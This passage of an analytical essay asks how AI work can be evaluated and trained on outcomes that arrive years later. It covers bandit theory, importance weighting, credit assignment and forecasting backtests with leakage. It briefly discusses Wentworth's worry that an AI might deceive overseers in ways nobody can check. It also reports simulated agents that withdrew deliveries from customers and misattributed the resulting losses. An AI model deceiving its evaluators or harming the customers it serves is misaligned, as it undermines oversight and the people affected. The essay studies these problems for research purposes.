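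Another way to estimate the noise is to ask two decision-makers about the same case. In *The American Jury* (1966), Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked the judges in about 3,500 criminal trials how they would have decided without a jury. The judges agreed with the jury in just over three-quarters of the trials. Some of the disagreement reflects differences in values, and juries exist partly to bring in values that a judge may not share. But the disagreement also means that a single verdict depends a good deal on who gives it.

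### Prices today and returns later

Market prices move much faster than courts. If the ministry announced the tutoring plan on a weekday morning, shares in a listed tutoring company would probably jump within minutes. The new price would be a forecast of the company's earnings by people with their own money at stake, which makes it a kind of approval in advance. The outcome feedback is the return that shareholders receive over the next ten years, which shows how accurate that forecast was.

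Both are about money. The company might prosper because the ministry signed a generous contract, even if the pupils learned nothing. Most work also never gets a market price of its own. The tutoring plan, for example, is a ministry document that would at most be one of many influences on the value of a few companies.

Economists also find it hard to tell how often prices are wrong. To test a share price, they need an independent estimate of what the share was worth, and if the two differ, the estimate may be wrong. Later returns don't settle the question either, because the answer depends on when they are measured. Amazon's shares lost more than 90% of their value between December 1999 and the autumn of 2001, and anyone judging the investment then would have called it a disaster. After twenty years, the same shares were worth more than fifteen times their 1999 peak price.

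### How many years it takes to tell skill from luck

Investors face a harder problem when they try to judge the person who chose the shares. A fund manager who beats the market one year may be skilled or lucky, and only a longer record can separate the two. The length of record can be worked out from two quantities. Let *α* be the manager's true average return each year above that of the market, and let *σ* be the standard deviation of that excess return, which measures how much it varies from year to year. Investors call the ratio of the two the information ratio:

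IR = *α* / *σ*

After *T* years, the average of the observed excess returns has a standard error of *σ* / √*T*. The usual test divides the average by its standard error to get a number called *t*, and a value of about 2 is the conventional threshold for ruling out luck. For a manager whose observed average equals the true one,

*t* = *α* / (*σ* / √*T*) = IR × √*T*

and therefore

*T* = (*t* / IR)²

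Suppose a fund beats the market by an average of 2 percentage points a year, and that margin has a standard deviation of 4 points. Its information ratio (IR) is 2 / 4 = 0.5, so it needs (2 / 0.5)² = 16 years of returns to reach a t-statistic of 2. With an IR of 0.3 it needs about 44 years, which is longer than most careers. *Active Portfolio Management*, a standard textbook by Richard Grinold and Ronald Kahn, rates an IR of 0.5 as good and 1.0 as exceptional.

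Even these figures are optimistic. After 16 years, a manager with a true IR of 0.5 has only an even chance of being above the threshold, because bad luck will leave half of such managers below it. An investor who wants an 80% chance of recognising the skill must wait about twice as long:

| IR | Years until *t* is expected to reach 2 | Years for an 80% chance that it does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 44 | 90 |
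| 0.5 | 16 | 32 |
| 1.0 | 4 | 8 |
| 2.0 | 1 | 2 |

The test also produces false positives. Out of 1,000 managers with no skill, about 23 will pass by luck, and those are the ones who will advertise their results. Managers with poor records tend to close their funds, so their results often drop out of the comparison.

Measuring returns more often doesn't reveal skill any sooner. With monthly rather than annual figures, the average excess return is a twelfth as large and its standard deviation shrinks only by the square root of twelve, but there are twelve times as many observations, so *t* comes out the same. Making more independent bets does help. By Grinold and Kahn's rule of thumb, the IR grows with the square root of the number of independent bets per year, for a given level of skill on each bet. A manager who makes four times as many bets therefore doubles the IR and needs a quarter of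 the time. The total number of bets needed stays the same, so a high-frequency trader may demonstrate skill within months, while someone who makes two large investments a year may never do so.

An AI system that managed money would have one advantage in this test, since its fixed parameters wouldn't tire or change its approach with age. But it would probably be replaced too soon. To reach *t* = 2 in GPT-5's sixteen months, a system would need an IR of about 1.7, well above what Grinold and Kahn call exceptional.

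### What buyers fail to notice

Most products don't have a share price, so market feedback on them comes mainly from what people buy. The AI safety researcher John Wentworth doubts that this feedback works well. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he looks around his house at the keyboard, desk, refrigerator and flip-flops. He believes that if he picked one at random and researched it thoroughly, he would usually find flaws that made his life worse and that he would gladly have paid to remove. He didn't notice them in the shop, so they didn't affect what he bought, and the manufacturer had no reason to fix them.

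Wentworth gives the example of a badly arranged desk. He has often sat at one until his neck grew sore, then realised that the screen was at an awkward height. The pain came well after the purchase, and he had to investigate to connect it with the furniture. He expects that if people hand AI safety research over to AI systems, as Christiano hopes they can, the work will similarly be bad in ways that the people paying for it don't know to look for.

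In the best reply, a commenter on the post argues that Wentworth is attacking the wrong claim. Christiano's side holds that checking work is easier than producing it, which can be true even if checking is hard. A refrigerator's hidden faults would count against this only if it were easier for a buyer to build a better refrigerator than to notice the faults. Other commenters add that they can tell whether a bottle leaks without knowing how to make one, and that a shopper has limited time for each purchase. One says that when he looks into popular products, he mostly finds merits he hadn't expected.

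Wentworth answers that a single property nobody can check can be enough to make a powerful AI system unsafe. If people's safety depends on the system not deceiving them, and nobody can check whether it is, being able to check many other properties hardly helps.

The reply succeeds as a defence of buying things, since people who cannot build a refrigerator are better off with a flawed one than with none. But whether work is human-evaluable depends partly on what happens if people miss something. A missed flaw in a chair causes a sore neck, while a missed flaw in the tutoring plan could set thousands of children back a year. Wentworth's evidence is thin, though. It is mainly his impressions of his own belongings, and he concedes that a proper test would require expensive research into many products. It still seems safe to make the narrower claim that sales reflect what customers could see when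 they bought something, plus whatever reviews and returns add later, and are least informative about faults that take years to appear.

### History and the missing comparison

The long-run outcome of a policy comes closest to what people want to know. For the tutoring plan, the evidence will be in the pupils' earnings records. But there is no ruling on a particular day, as there is in court, and the records show only what happened with the policy in place. Working out the policy's effect also requires knowing what would have happened without it, which historians call the *counterfactual*.

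The ministry's trial leaves some schools without tutors for three years, which provides a comparison. Most large decisions have none. Before 1 January 2000, governments and companies spent heavily on repairing software that stored years as two digits. Few systems failed, and people still disagree about whether the repairs prevented a disaster or were largely unnecessary, because successful prevention often looks like wasted effort. Plans that nobody adopts have no outcomes, so judging an adviser by outcomes misses any good ideas that were rejected.

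Economists can sometimes estimate, after an event, what would have happened without it. *Comparative Politics and the Synthetic Control Method* (Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller, 2015) estimates that German reunification lowered West German income by about $1,600 per person per year, on average, between 1990 and 2003. It compares West Germany with a weighted mix of Austria, the United States, Japan, Switzerland and the Netherlands that closely matched its economy before 1990. This is much better than a simple before-and-after comparison, but it assumes that the mix would have kept matching West Germany without reunification, which nobody can check. The estimate also came 25 years after the event.

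Even when everyone agrees on the outcome, they may not know whose work caused it. Wentworth imagines a company in which 100 workers each build one part of an expensive product, and the product fails if any part does. When the product launches and fails, the worker who made the backup yellow connector still doesn't know whether the connector was good, and finding out would be a large project. Whoever wrote the tutoring plan would be in a similar position if the pupils did badly, since the cause might be the plan, the tutors, the larger classes or something that happened ten years later.

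### Forecasts that somebody checked decades later

Forecasts avoid part of this problem because checking them doesn't require a counterfactual. If an expert gives a 20% chance that a certain country will have nuclear weapons within 25 years, evaluators can later check whether it had them. Long-range forecasts should therefore be among the easiest long-term work to evaluate, but few people have made ones that can be scored.

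In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), a review for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser studied past forecasting exercises that had looked at least ten years ahead and found it difficult to learn much from them. Forecasters had often worded their predictions too vaguely for anyone to judge, and after ten or twenty years it was too late to ask what they had meant. They also rarely said how confident they were, and there was usually no simple baseline, such as a forecast that nothing would change, to show how hard the questions had been. The review therefore leaves open how accurate long-range forecasts are.

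In 1988 and 1997, Philip Tetlock asked experts for the probabilities of slow-moving political changes over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski, Satopää and colleagues, 2023) reports the results. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which national borders would change. Accuracy also fell faster over time on the topics where specialists had no advantage at short range. The questions were relatively easy, because borders and nuclear arsenals change so rarely that "no change" is usually a good guess. Results over 25 years might well be worse on faster-moving subjects.

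The study also shows that even after a quarter of a century, the forecasters' ranking depends partly on whether a few events happened. Tetlock and colleagues rescored the forecasts as if history had gone differently. The specialists' lead would have been larger if Iran had acquired a nuclear weapon before 2022, and would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war.

### Judging an adviser by results

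People tend to read too much into a single outcome. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey tested this in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (1988), a set of five experiments with undergraduates. In one case, a 55-year-old man has a heart condition that stops him from working. An operation would relieve the pain and add about five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from the surgery. His doctor decides to operate. The students rated such decisions after learning whether each had turned out well or badly, and they understood that they had all the relevant information the decision-maker had.

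Participants rated the thinking behind a decision more highly when the outcome was good, and they were more willing to let the person who made it decide for them. Those who were asked whether outcomes should affect their ratings generally said no, but outcomes affected them anyway. Christiano's bridge example illustrates the same mistake.

Learning from outcomes is sometimes reasonable. A minister who hires an adviser usually can't see how the adviser reasons, so the results are evidence, though weaker evidence than most people would guess. Baron and Hershey's students, however, could see everything the doctor knew, so the result gave them no further reason to think the decision was good or bad.

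Suppose good advisers succeed 70% of the time and poor ones 50% of the time, and the minister starts out thinking that a new adviser is equally likely to be either. After one success, the probability that the adviser is good is

0.7 / (0.7 + 0.5) ≈ 58%

After one failure it is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.5), or 37.5%. Each success multiplies the odds that the adviser is good by 0.7 / 0.5 = 1.4, and each failure multiplies them by 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. To be 95% sure, the minister needs odds of 19 to 1. An unbroken run of nine successes would be enough, but good advisers also fail three times in ten. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, so the average gain per outcome for a good adviser is

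0.7 × ln 1.4 + 0.3 × ln 0.6 ≈ 0.082

Since ln 19 is about 2.94, the minister needs roughly 2.94 / 0.082, or 36, independent outcomes to reach odds of 19 to 1. Even then, about 9% of good advisers will have been so unlucky that the minister should think them more likely to be poor. As with fund managers, the number of outcomes needed rises steeply as the difference in skill shrinks. If good advisers succeed only 60% of the time, the minister needs about 146.

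If each reform takes three years to show results, a human adviser could hardly collect 36 results in a career without working on many reforms at once. An AI system could advise 36 ministries in the same week and have all the results after three years. But the results would not be independent, because the system would probably make the same mistake in several countries, and one global recession could spoil most of the reforms. If each pair of results had a correlation of just 0.2, the 36 would carry about as much information as four or five independent results.

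## Why can a verdict that is years away not be fed into training?

A developer that wanted to train on slow verdicts could wait for them. It would store the tutoring plan and the model that wrote it, then adjust the model's parameters three years later, when the trial's results came out. Researchers have studied learners that receive feedback late and found that delay alone can reduce their performance surprisingly little.

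### The case for waiting

Much of this work concerns *bandits*, a family of problems named after slot machines. A learner chooses again and again among several options that pay uncertain rewards, and it can find out which is best only by trying them. Its *regret* is the total reward it can expect to lose compared with choosing the best option every time. Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, worked out how much a delay can add to regret when each option's rewards are random draws from a distribution that never changes:

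*R*(*n*) ≤ *R*₀(*n*) + Σ Δᵢ × *G*ᵢ

- *R*(*n*) is the regret after *n* choices when rewards arrive late.
- *R*₀(*n*) is the regret of the same learning method when rewards arrive at once.
- Δᵢ is the gap between the average reward of the best option and that of option *i*.
- *G*ᵢ is the expected peak number of rewards from option *i* that are outstanding at any one time.
- Σ means that the products Δᵢ × *G*ᵢ are added up over all the options.

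The proof relies on a procedure in which software keeps a queue of late rewards for each option. When an ordinary learning method selects an option, the software supplies a reward from that option's queue. If the queue is empty, the software keeps choosing the option until a reward arrives. The ordinary method therefore learns as if there were no delay, and the only extra loss comes from repeating a poor option while waiting for its reward.

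Suppose a ministry picks one of two reading programmes for one school each week. The better programme works in 60% of schools and the other in 50%, a gap of 0.1. If each result takes three years, the ministry is waiting for at most about 156 results at any time. The delay therefore leads to at most 0.1 × 156, or about 16, fewer successful schools. Over thirty years and 1,560 schools, that is 1% of the total, and the share keeps falling as the ministry continues.

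The results are worse if rewards can change in any way at all (the adversarial case). *Delayed Bandits* (Esposito, Masoudian and colleagues, 2023) gives the regret as roughly √((*K* + *d*)*T*), for *K* options, *T* choices and a delay of *d* choices. This still grows more slowly than *T*, so the average loss per choice shrinks towards zero. *Learning Adversarial Markov Decision Processes with Delayed Feedback* (Lancewicki, Rosenberg and Mansour, 2020) proves similar results for tasks in which each attempt involves a series of decisions.

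Short delays cause little trouble in practice either. In *FutureWorld*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave three small language models 500 questions each evening about events due the next day, such as the highest temperature in Dallas. The models searched the web and made four forecasts for each question. The software stored these attempts, looked up the answers the following evening, and updated the models' parameters. Over eight days of training, the forecasts generally became more accurate.

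### What the theory takes for granted

The result for random rewards depends on several assumptions, some of which are easy to miss:

- The problem stays the same, so a reward from three years ago is still a good guide to the next choice.
- The learner that made the choice is still there to receive the reward.
- The length of the delay has nothing to do with how good the result is.
- Mistakes are bearable, since regret is a sum in which later successes make up for earlier failures. Irreversible harm breaks this assumption.

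The assumption about the length of the delay fails for courts, which may never rule on a clear contract. It is doubtful even over a single day. About 36% of Han and colleagues' questions had no answer on time, partly because some events had been postponed or cancelled, and the team discarded those questions. If postponed events differ from the rest, the model learns from a skewed sample. Han and colleagues leave longer delays to future work.

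The need for a stable problem is more serious. *Non-Stationary Delayed Bandits with Intermediate Observations* (Vernade, György and Mann, 2020) considers a learner whose best option changes over time. If the world changes abruptly every *D* choices and feedback takes *D* choices to arrive, the feedback is always out of date and the learner can learn nothing from it. The paper shows that early signals can help if they keep a stable relationship with the final result. Without such signals, the bandit results help only when the delay is short compared with how long the problem and the learner both last.

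### The model has been replaced

Language models do not last long by this standard. The research organisation Epoch AI combines more than fifty benchmarks into a capabilities index and records which model has led it. GPT-4 held the lead for 352 days from March 2023. Seventeen other models had taken the lead by June 2026, and the median one kept it for about seven weeks. At that rate, a five-year verdict takes as long as some 37 successive leads:

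(5 × 52) / 7 ≈ 37

This figure overstates how often any one developer replaces its models, because the lead passes between companies. Epoch AI also counts any rise in the estimated score as a change of leader, even one within the margin of error. If models stay in service for twelve to sixteen months, like Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5, a single developer would go through four or five of them during a five-year wait.

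If the developer has kept the old parameters, it can still make the update, but this would slightly improve a model that its customers stopped using years ago. To benefit from the verdict, the developer would need to apply it to the model it is training now, which did not write the plan.

### Scores for another model's answers

Reinforcement learning usually trains a model on its own answers. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) defines the standard objective as the average score of responses drawn from the current model. Answers from an older model come from a different distribution, so their average score does not measure this objective.

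Statisticians have a correction for this called *importance weighting*. They multiply each old answer's score by a weight:

*w* = (probability that the new model gives this answer) / (probability that the old model gives it)

Each answer is weighted by how likely the new model is to give it compared with the old model, so an answer that is twice as likely counts double. If the old model could have produced every answer the new one might give, the weighted average approaches the correct value as the number of answers grows, but the number needed can be impractically large.

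A language model writes an answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The weight for a whole answer is therefore the product of the ratios for all its tokens. Suppose that at each step the old model chose between two tokens with equal probability, while the new model prefers one of them at 60% to 40%. Each ratio is then either 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 or 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. The ratio averages 1, as it should, but its square averages

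(1.2² + 0.8²) / 2 = 1.04

After *L* independent tokens the square of the weight averages 1.04 to the power *L*, and the variance of the weight is that number minus one. By a common rule of thumb, the average squared weight is also the number of old answers needed to match one fresh answer. The table compares this case with one in which the new model's preference is only 51% to 49%:

| Tokens in the answer | Old answers per fresh one, at 51% to 49% | Old answers per fresh one, at 60% to 40% |
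|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 1.04 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 1.5 | about 10¹⁷ |

These numbers are only illustrative, because real models agree almost completely about some tokens and disagree sharply about others. But they show why developers can reuse answers from a few training steps ago and would struggle to reuse answers from a model several years old. A tutoring plan of a few pages easily exceeds 1,000 tokens. At the higher rate of disagreement, almost every stored plan would have a weight near zero, and a few unusual plans would dominate the average.

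Developers often cap the weights to keep them from growing too large. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) caps each token's ratio at 4. Capping makes the weighted average inexact, and the error grows as the models become more different.

A cruder approach is to train the new model to imitate old answers that turned out well. Bansal and colleagues tried this in a simulated produce wholesaler, where a model buys stock every morning for 90 days. They trained an open model on 65,235 recorded actions from 44 high-profit runs by leading models. It became much better at predicting the recorded actions, but when it took over the business on day 60, technical failures such as malformed commands ended 17 of its 24 attempts early, and none of the 24 beat the original run. Bansal and colleagues suspect this happened because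 the public records left out the private reasoning behind the actions. This was one experiment with one model, and imitation often works better. Still, a developer with a successful plan from 2026 would have the same problem if nobody had kept the reasoning that produced it.

A new model can also learn from an old verdict indirectly, by reading about it or by practising on questions whose answers people now know, but then the verdict is not a score of the new model's own plans.

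### Whose work produced the result

Even if the original model were still in training, the developer would have to decide which parts of the plan the verdict applied to. Computer scientists call this problem *credit assignment*, and Marvin Minsky wrote about it in 1961. The common training method that DeepSeek used gives every token in an answer the same advantage. If the tutored pupils did well, training would reinforce the passage about tutors, the passage about larger classes and the choice of headings equally. The effects of irrelevant features would average out over many varied plans, but they can't when there is only one.

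Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, calculated how quickly the problem grows with the length of a task. If a model has to get all *n* steps right and gets each one right with probability *p*, it completes the task with probability *pⁿ*. When the only score comes at the end, the signal-to-noise ratio of the training update is proportional to *p*^(*n*/2). Averaging over *N* attempts improves that ratio by a factor of √*N*, so the number of attempts needed grows in proportion to 1/*pⁿ*. With a 90% chance of success at each step, 1/*pⁿ* is about 3 for ten steps, 194 for fifty, and 38,000 for a hundred.

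Fu and colleagues largely remove this growth by giving credit for intermediate results. They take a worked solution to each problem, extract its intermediate points, and reward an attempt for each new point it reaches. An attempt that reaches the right answer by a shortcut still gets full marks. This helped their models learn from mathematics problems on which they learned nothing from a single final score. But the method needs a worked solution, and nobody has one for a task such as raising the future earnings of children who are now six.

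Unlike a mathematician, the ministry also relies on other people to carry out most of the steps, from the head teachers who choose the tutors to the employers who set the wages. The trial's comparison schools help a great deal, because a recession or a change of minister affects both groups, but they can't separate the plan's effect from the effect of how particular schools carried it out. If the ministry later gave extra help to the pupils who had missed out, the comparison would be less useful for judging earnings.

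Tracing results to their causes is difficult even with good records and a delay of weeks. In Bansal and colleagues' simulation, some customers who receive short deliveries gradually order less. Nine leading models ran 323 simulated quarters with such customers. In 69 of those quarters (21%), the model's notes or reasoning linked falling orders to its own earlier short deliveries. The model also protected all six customers' deliveries within three days of making that link in only 12 quarters. These figures make the models look worse as a group than they were, because some had protected their customers from the start. But in one run, Claude Opus 5.5 attributed falling orders to outside demand on day 33 and did not protect deliveries until day 71. Tracing results would be harder for a system that helped to set school policy, because twenty years of other people's decisions would also affect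 them.

### Too few verdicts

Enough verdicts would ease most of these difficulties, because noise averages out, but slow institutions produce few verdicts. A yes-or-no verdict carries at most one bit of information, so SCORE's 274 replication verdicts carry at most 274 bits, about enough to store 34 characters of plain text.

This comparison has limits, because a model already trained on much of the internet may need only a little feedback to improve. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a forecasting model on 5,120 yes-or-no events, whose outcomes could be stored in the space of about 640 characters of text. A standard measure of the model's error fell by 27% on separate questions written by people. Bansal and colleagues used even fewer scores to train a model by reinforcement learning, with four updates of sixteen attempts each. The model then withdrew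 protection from its customers about once per quarter, compared with nearly six times before.

It was harder to tell whether the business was better off. On twelve test quarters, the trained model lost $1,489 less per quarter than the untrained one, but the standard error was $1,133, so the difference could easily be luck. Scarce verdicts therefore make both training and testing harder, because a developer needs one set to train the model and another to find out whether the training helped. With a three-year trial, the second set might not arrive until six years after the work began.

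### The plans nobody tried

Methods like DeepSeek's score each answer relative to the others in its group, and Turtel and colleagues use only the answer's score minus the group's average, called its advantage. If a ministry carries out only one plan, only that plan has an outcome to score, so the group contains one answer. The average is then that answer's own score, and the advantage is always zero, which leaves no training signal.

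This difficulty doesn't arise for forecasts. Suppose a model makes four forecasts of whether the tutored pupils will read better than the others after three years, and they do. Turtel and colleagues' rule scores each forecast as ln *p*, where *p* is its probability for what happened. Now suppose the model also writes four plans for helping weak readers, and the ministry chooses tutoring. After three years, the tutored pupils are four points ahead on a reading test.

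| Forecast | Score | Advantage | Plan | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | −0.11 | +0.64 | Tutoring | 4 points | unknown |
| 70% | −0.36 | +0.39 | Teacher training | none | unknown |
| 40% | −0.92 | −0.17 | Free books | none | unknown |
| 20% | −1.61 | −0.86 | Longer school day | none | unknown |

We can score all four forecasts against the trial's result, because the pupils would have learned just as much whatever the model predicted. Training can then favour the 90% forecast over the 20% one. But the result scores only one of the four plans, tutoring, because the others weren't tried. Tutoring may have been the best plan, or teacher training might have raised scores by eight points. The trial shows that tutoring was better than doing nothing, which is useful to the ministry, but it doesn't show which of the four plans the model should have preferred.

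Joulani and colleagues' paper distinguishes *full information*, where the learner finds out what every option would have earned, as it does with forecasts, from *bandit feedback*, where it finds out only what its chosen option earned. Bandit learners still succeed, but only because they face the same choice many times and can try another option later.

A simulation can restore the missing comparisons by rewinding time. Bansal and colleagues returned their wholesaler to a morning late in the quarter and let the model continue from it four times, with the same customers and the same chance events. In one such group, the four attempts ended the quarter with losses of $2,725, $2,883, $3,725 and $3,737. The recorded run used for comparison had lost $3,632, so training rewarded the first two attempts and penalised the others. When all four attempts in a group beat the recorded run, or none did,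 the model learned nothing from that group. This happened in half of the sixteen groups, even though the simulation could be rewound perfectly.

Some methods don't need rival plans because they compare a plan's result with a prediction of it. If a separate model had predicted that tutoring would raise scores by three points, the actual rise of four would count as a success. The prediction has to come from earlier verdicts on similar plans or from somebody's judgement. If a better-informed prediction would have been five points, training has rewarded a disappointing plan.

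Training a good forecaster instead, and having it pick the plan with the best predicted result, probably helps but doesn't fully solve the problem. To choose among the plans, the model needs four conditional forecasts: how much pupils would gain *if* the ministry tried tutoring, *if* it tried teacher training, and so on. After the ministry chooses tutoring, only the tutoring forecast can be scored. If the model's forecast for teacher training is too low, it will never recommend that plan, so no outcome will correct the mistake.

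### What more time or money would fix

Most of these obstacles are matters of degree. A funder could pay for more trials, and carefully chosen comparison groups could remove some of the influence of other people's decisions. If AI progress slowed, developers might keep a model long enough to learn how its work turned out, and its successors might be similar enough for its scores to be reused. Difficulties that grow exponentially, such as the variance of importance weights, can still be insurmountable in practice, but they shrink just as quickly as the models become more similar or the task gets shorter.

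The fixes also tend to interfere with one another. Waiting for more verdicts means the model is older when they arrive. Pooling verdicts on work by several generations of models provides more data, but most of it comes from models unlike the one in training.

The lack of results for untried plans can also be partly remedied. The ministry could randomly divide 400 schools among the four plans and have a score for each plan after three years. That would be expensive, but it would give the training method a proper group to compare. However, the trial would capture only effects that appear within a single school. A hundred schools might easily find enough tutors when a whole country could not, which was the reading researchers' concern.

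When a country makes a decision only once, the option it rejects is never tried. West Germany could not reunify with the East in some regions and stay separate in others to see which worked better. An adviser who recommended staying separate in 1990 will therefore have no outcome to learn from, however long they wait.

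## Can a model learn from verdicts already delivered on past cases?

A developer can avoid most of the wait by using past cases whose outcomes are already known. The developer picks a past date, hides everything that came later, asks a model to predict what will happen, and immediately scores the prediction against what happened. Forecasters call this a *backtest*. It suits language models because their original training data stop at some date, the *knowledge cutoff*, so developers can test them on later events that people already know about but those data don't cover. Researchers have mostly tried this with forecasts, because a known outcome can be used to score any number of competing forecasts, but only the one plan that somebody carried out.

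### Scoring a forecast about the past

To build the 5,120 training questions in *Future-as-Label*, Turtel and colleagues collected English-language news articles and dropped any without a clear publication date. For each question, they chose a cutoff date between July 2024 and January 2025, then had software write a yes-or-no question about something due to be settled later, using only the articles from before that date.

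The *predictor*, the language model in training, then saw only the earlier articles and reasoned its way to a probability. The *resolver*, a fixed language model from Google, read later articles and worked out whether the event had happened. The resolver never saw the forecasts, so the predictor could not raise its score by sounding persuasive. The team discarded questions that the resolver could not answer confidently.

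Under the logarithmic scoring rule described earlier, a forecast of 0.8 earns

- ln 0.8 ≈ −0.22 if the event happens
- ln 0.2 ≈ −1.61 if it doesn't

If the event really has an 80% chance, the 80% forecast scores 0.8 × (−0.22) + 0.2 × (−1.61), or about −0.50 on average. A forecast of 95% would average −0.64, and one of 60% would average −0.59. A model that has good grounds for 80% therefore does best by forecasting 80%. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property *proper*.

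Training can still penalize a sound forecast for bad luck when it compares that forecast with other attempts at the same question. Suppose four attempts gave 80%, 60%, 50% and 30%, and the event did not happen. Their scores are −1.61, −0.92, −0.69 and −0.36, with an average of −0.89. The 80% forecast therefore gets an advantage of −0.72, and the 30% forecast gets +0.54. Training pushes the model away from the reasoning behind the 80% forecast, which may have been sound. For a single event, this is the outcome bias that Baron and Hershey found in their students. Over thousands of events it mostly averages out, because sound 80% forecasts come true four times in five.

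Turtel and colleagues used DeepSeek's formula without dividing by the group's standard deviation. That division would make training favour the best of four similar forecasts, such as 80%, 81%, 82% and 83%, over the worst about as strongly as if they had ranged from 20% to 90%. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an earlier paper from the same team, warns that the standard formula can drive a forecasting model to extreme overconfidence or gibberish.

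### What the model gained

The group tested the trained model on 293 questions that people had written for the forecasting site Metaculus. One measure was the *Brier score*, the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where an event counts as 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and answering 50% to every question scores 0.25. The model scored 0.247 before training and 0.179 after. An untrained model with seven times as many parameters scored 0.211.

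Training also halved the calibration error, from 0.218 to 0.104. This error is the average gap between a model's confidence and how often its forecasts come true. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of its 80% forecasts come true. On another 500 questions, generated by the group's own software, the Brier score fell from 0.243 to 0.198.

These results should be read with caution, partly because Turtel and his colleagues work at Lightning Rod Labs, which sells training data of this kind. Their forecasts covered only days to several weeks. The trained model had also learned the outcomes of thousands of events from late 2024 and January 2025, so some of its advantage on questions from February onwards may come from newer knowledge rather than better judgement.

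The trained model was also compared only with other language models, and a much simpler rule can do well on such questions. The forecasting company Mantic described a similar project in Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* in March 2026, and noted that only 18.8% of the comparable questions in one Metaculus tournament had resolved to yes. Answering 18.8% to every question in a set with that share would give a Brier score of about 0.153, which is better than 0.179. The share among the 293 questions may have been very different, but without knowing it we can't tell how impressive the trained model was.

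Mantic did make this comparison, after training an open model on about 10,000 past questions. It used a scale where 0 means answering 50% to everything and 100 means perfect foresight. Always answering 18.8% scored 22.3, while the model scored 38.6 before training and 45.8 after, slightly above the best general-purpose models tested. Training raised the probability that the model typically gave to the true outcome from about 65% to 69%. The log score made training less stable, perhaps because its penalty for a confident mistake has no limit, so Mantic used the Brier score as the reward.

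Mantic's training questions ran from August 2024 to December 2025, while its test questions came from the second quarter of 2025. Training on later events could therefore have given the model hints about the test answers. Turtel and colleagues avoided this by testing only on questions from after their training period.

### Waiting a day instead

The FutureWorld system of Han and colleagues uses questions about events that have not happened yet, so there are no outcomes to hide from the model. It collects forecasts one evening and fills in their rewards the next. Its software gathers candidate events from 72 websites, writes about 2,000 questions a day and keeps about a quarter of them.

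The three models had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, and training made them better calibrated as well as more accurate. They also improved on a daily test that included multiple-choice and numerical questions, although they had trained only on yes-or-no ones. Some beat GPT-5.4 with web search on that test. Training used only about 2,600 answered questions.

These models chose their own searches, so training could improve how they looked for evidence as well as how they weighed it. But the searches could turn up the odds on betting sites such as Polymarket. Finding and copying a good forecast is useful when one exists, but nobody would have posted odds on the tutoring plan.

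FutureWorld largely prevents a model from reading the answer in advance, but its horizon is only one day. A developer that used its approach for the ministry's trial would again have to wait three years for the result.

### How the answer gets out

Backtests are faster, but information from after the chosen date often leaks into them. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) examined several published tests and found different kinds of leaks.

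One source of leaks is the model's own memory. Telling a model to ignore what happened after a certain date doesn't solve this, according to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), because models can't reliably tell which of their knowledge is too recent. Official cutoff dates are unreliable too. A version of GPT-4o with an official cutoff of October 2023 answered that it had no record of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When Paleka and colleagues instead told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. They concede that it may have guessed, since newspapers in October were already discussing a possible visit.

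The safest rule is to use only events from after the model's public release. Turtel and colleagues' test questions start in February 2025, but the Qwen3 model they trained came out at the end of April. Qwen3 has no official training cutoff, and *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) found that Qwen3 models gave inconsistent dates when asked for one, most often October 2023 or June 2024. The model scored poorly before Turtel and colleagues trained it, which suggests it remembered few of the answers, so the overlap probably matters little here, but it is hard to be sure.

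Search engines can also leak later knowledge. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" among pages dated before December 2018, and the results prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which few people outside the field had heard of before the pandemic. The search engine had ranked old pages using what people later cared about. Website owners also edit pages without changing the date. Chandak and colleagues therefore searched only stored monthly snapshots of the news, and gave the model nothing from the month before each answer.

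The wording of a question can also give away the answer. Chandak and colleagues had one language model write training questions from about 248,000 news articles published between June 2023 and April 2025. A second model checked the questions and rewrote the parts that revealed the answer. More than 40% of the questions selected for the dataset had this problem, even though the first model had been told to avoid it. The team kept 52,183 of about 745,000 candidate questions. When they didn't remove the leaks, training made the forecasts worse, possibly because the model learned to look for hints that real questions don't contain.

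Even a slight leak can distort the results a good deal. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, model a leak as a pull towards the true outcome:

forecast = (1 − *w*) × honest forecast + *w* × outcome

Here *w* is the share of the leaked information that the model uses. Suppose the model would forecast 0.3 without the leak, and the event happens. The squared error of that forecast is 0.49. If *w* is a half, the forecast becomes 0.65 and the squared error falls by three-quarters, to about 0.12.

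Leaks are also hard to detect. Auditors usually compare a model's scores on questions from before and after its cutoff, and suspect a leak if it does better on the earlier ones. Zhang and Stadie made a similar comparison for five leading models, using only questions resolved at least thirty days after each model's cutoff. None of the models could have memorised the answers, yet four did significantly better on the older questions, probably because a model's knowledge gradually goes out of date after its cutoff. Zhang and Stadie prove that an auditor cannot distinguish this effect from a leak using scores alone. The auditor also needs a control, such as a sudden jump in error exactly at a known cutoff, or a second model that certainly never saw the answers. With these methods, they found one sign of leakage in the leading models they examined, and no significant leakage in five others that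 the usual comparison would have flagged. Backtests therefore seem usable, but only with such a control.

### Questions that happen to have answers

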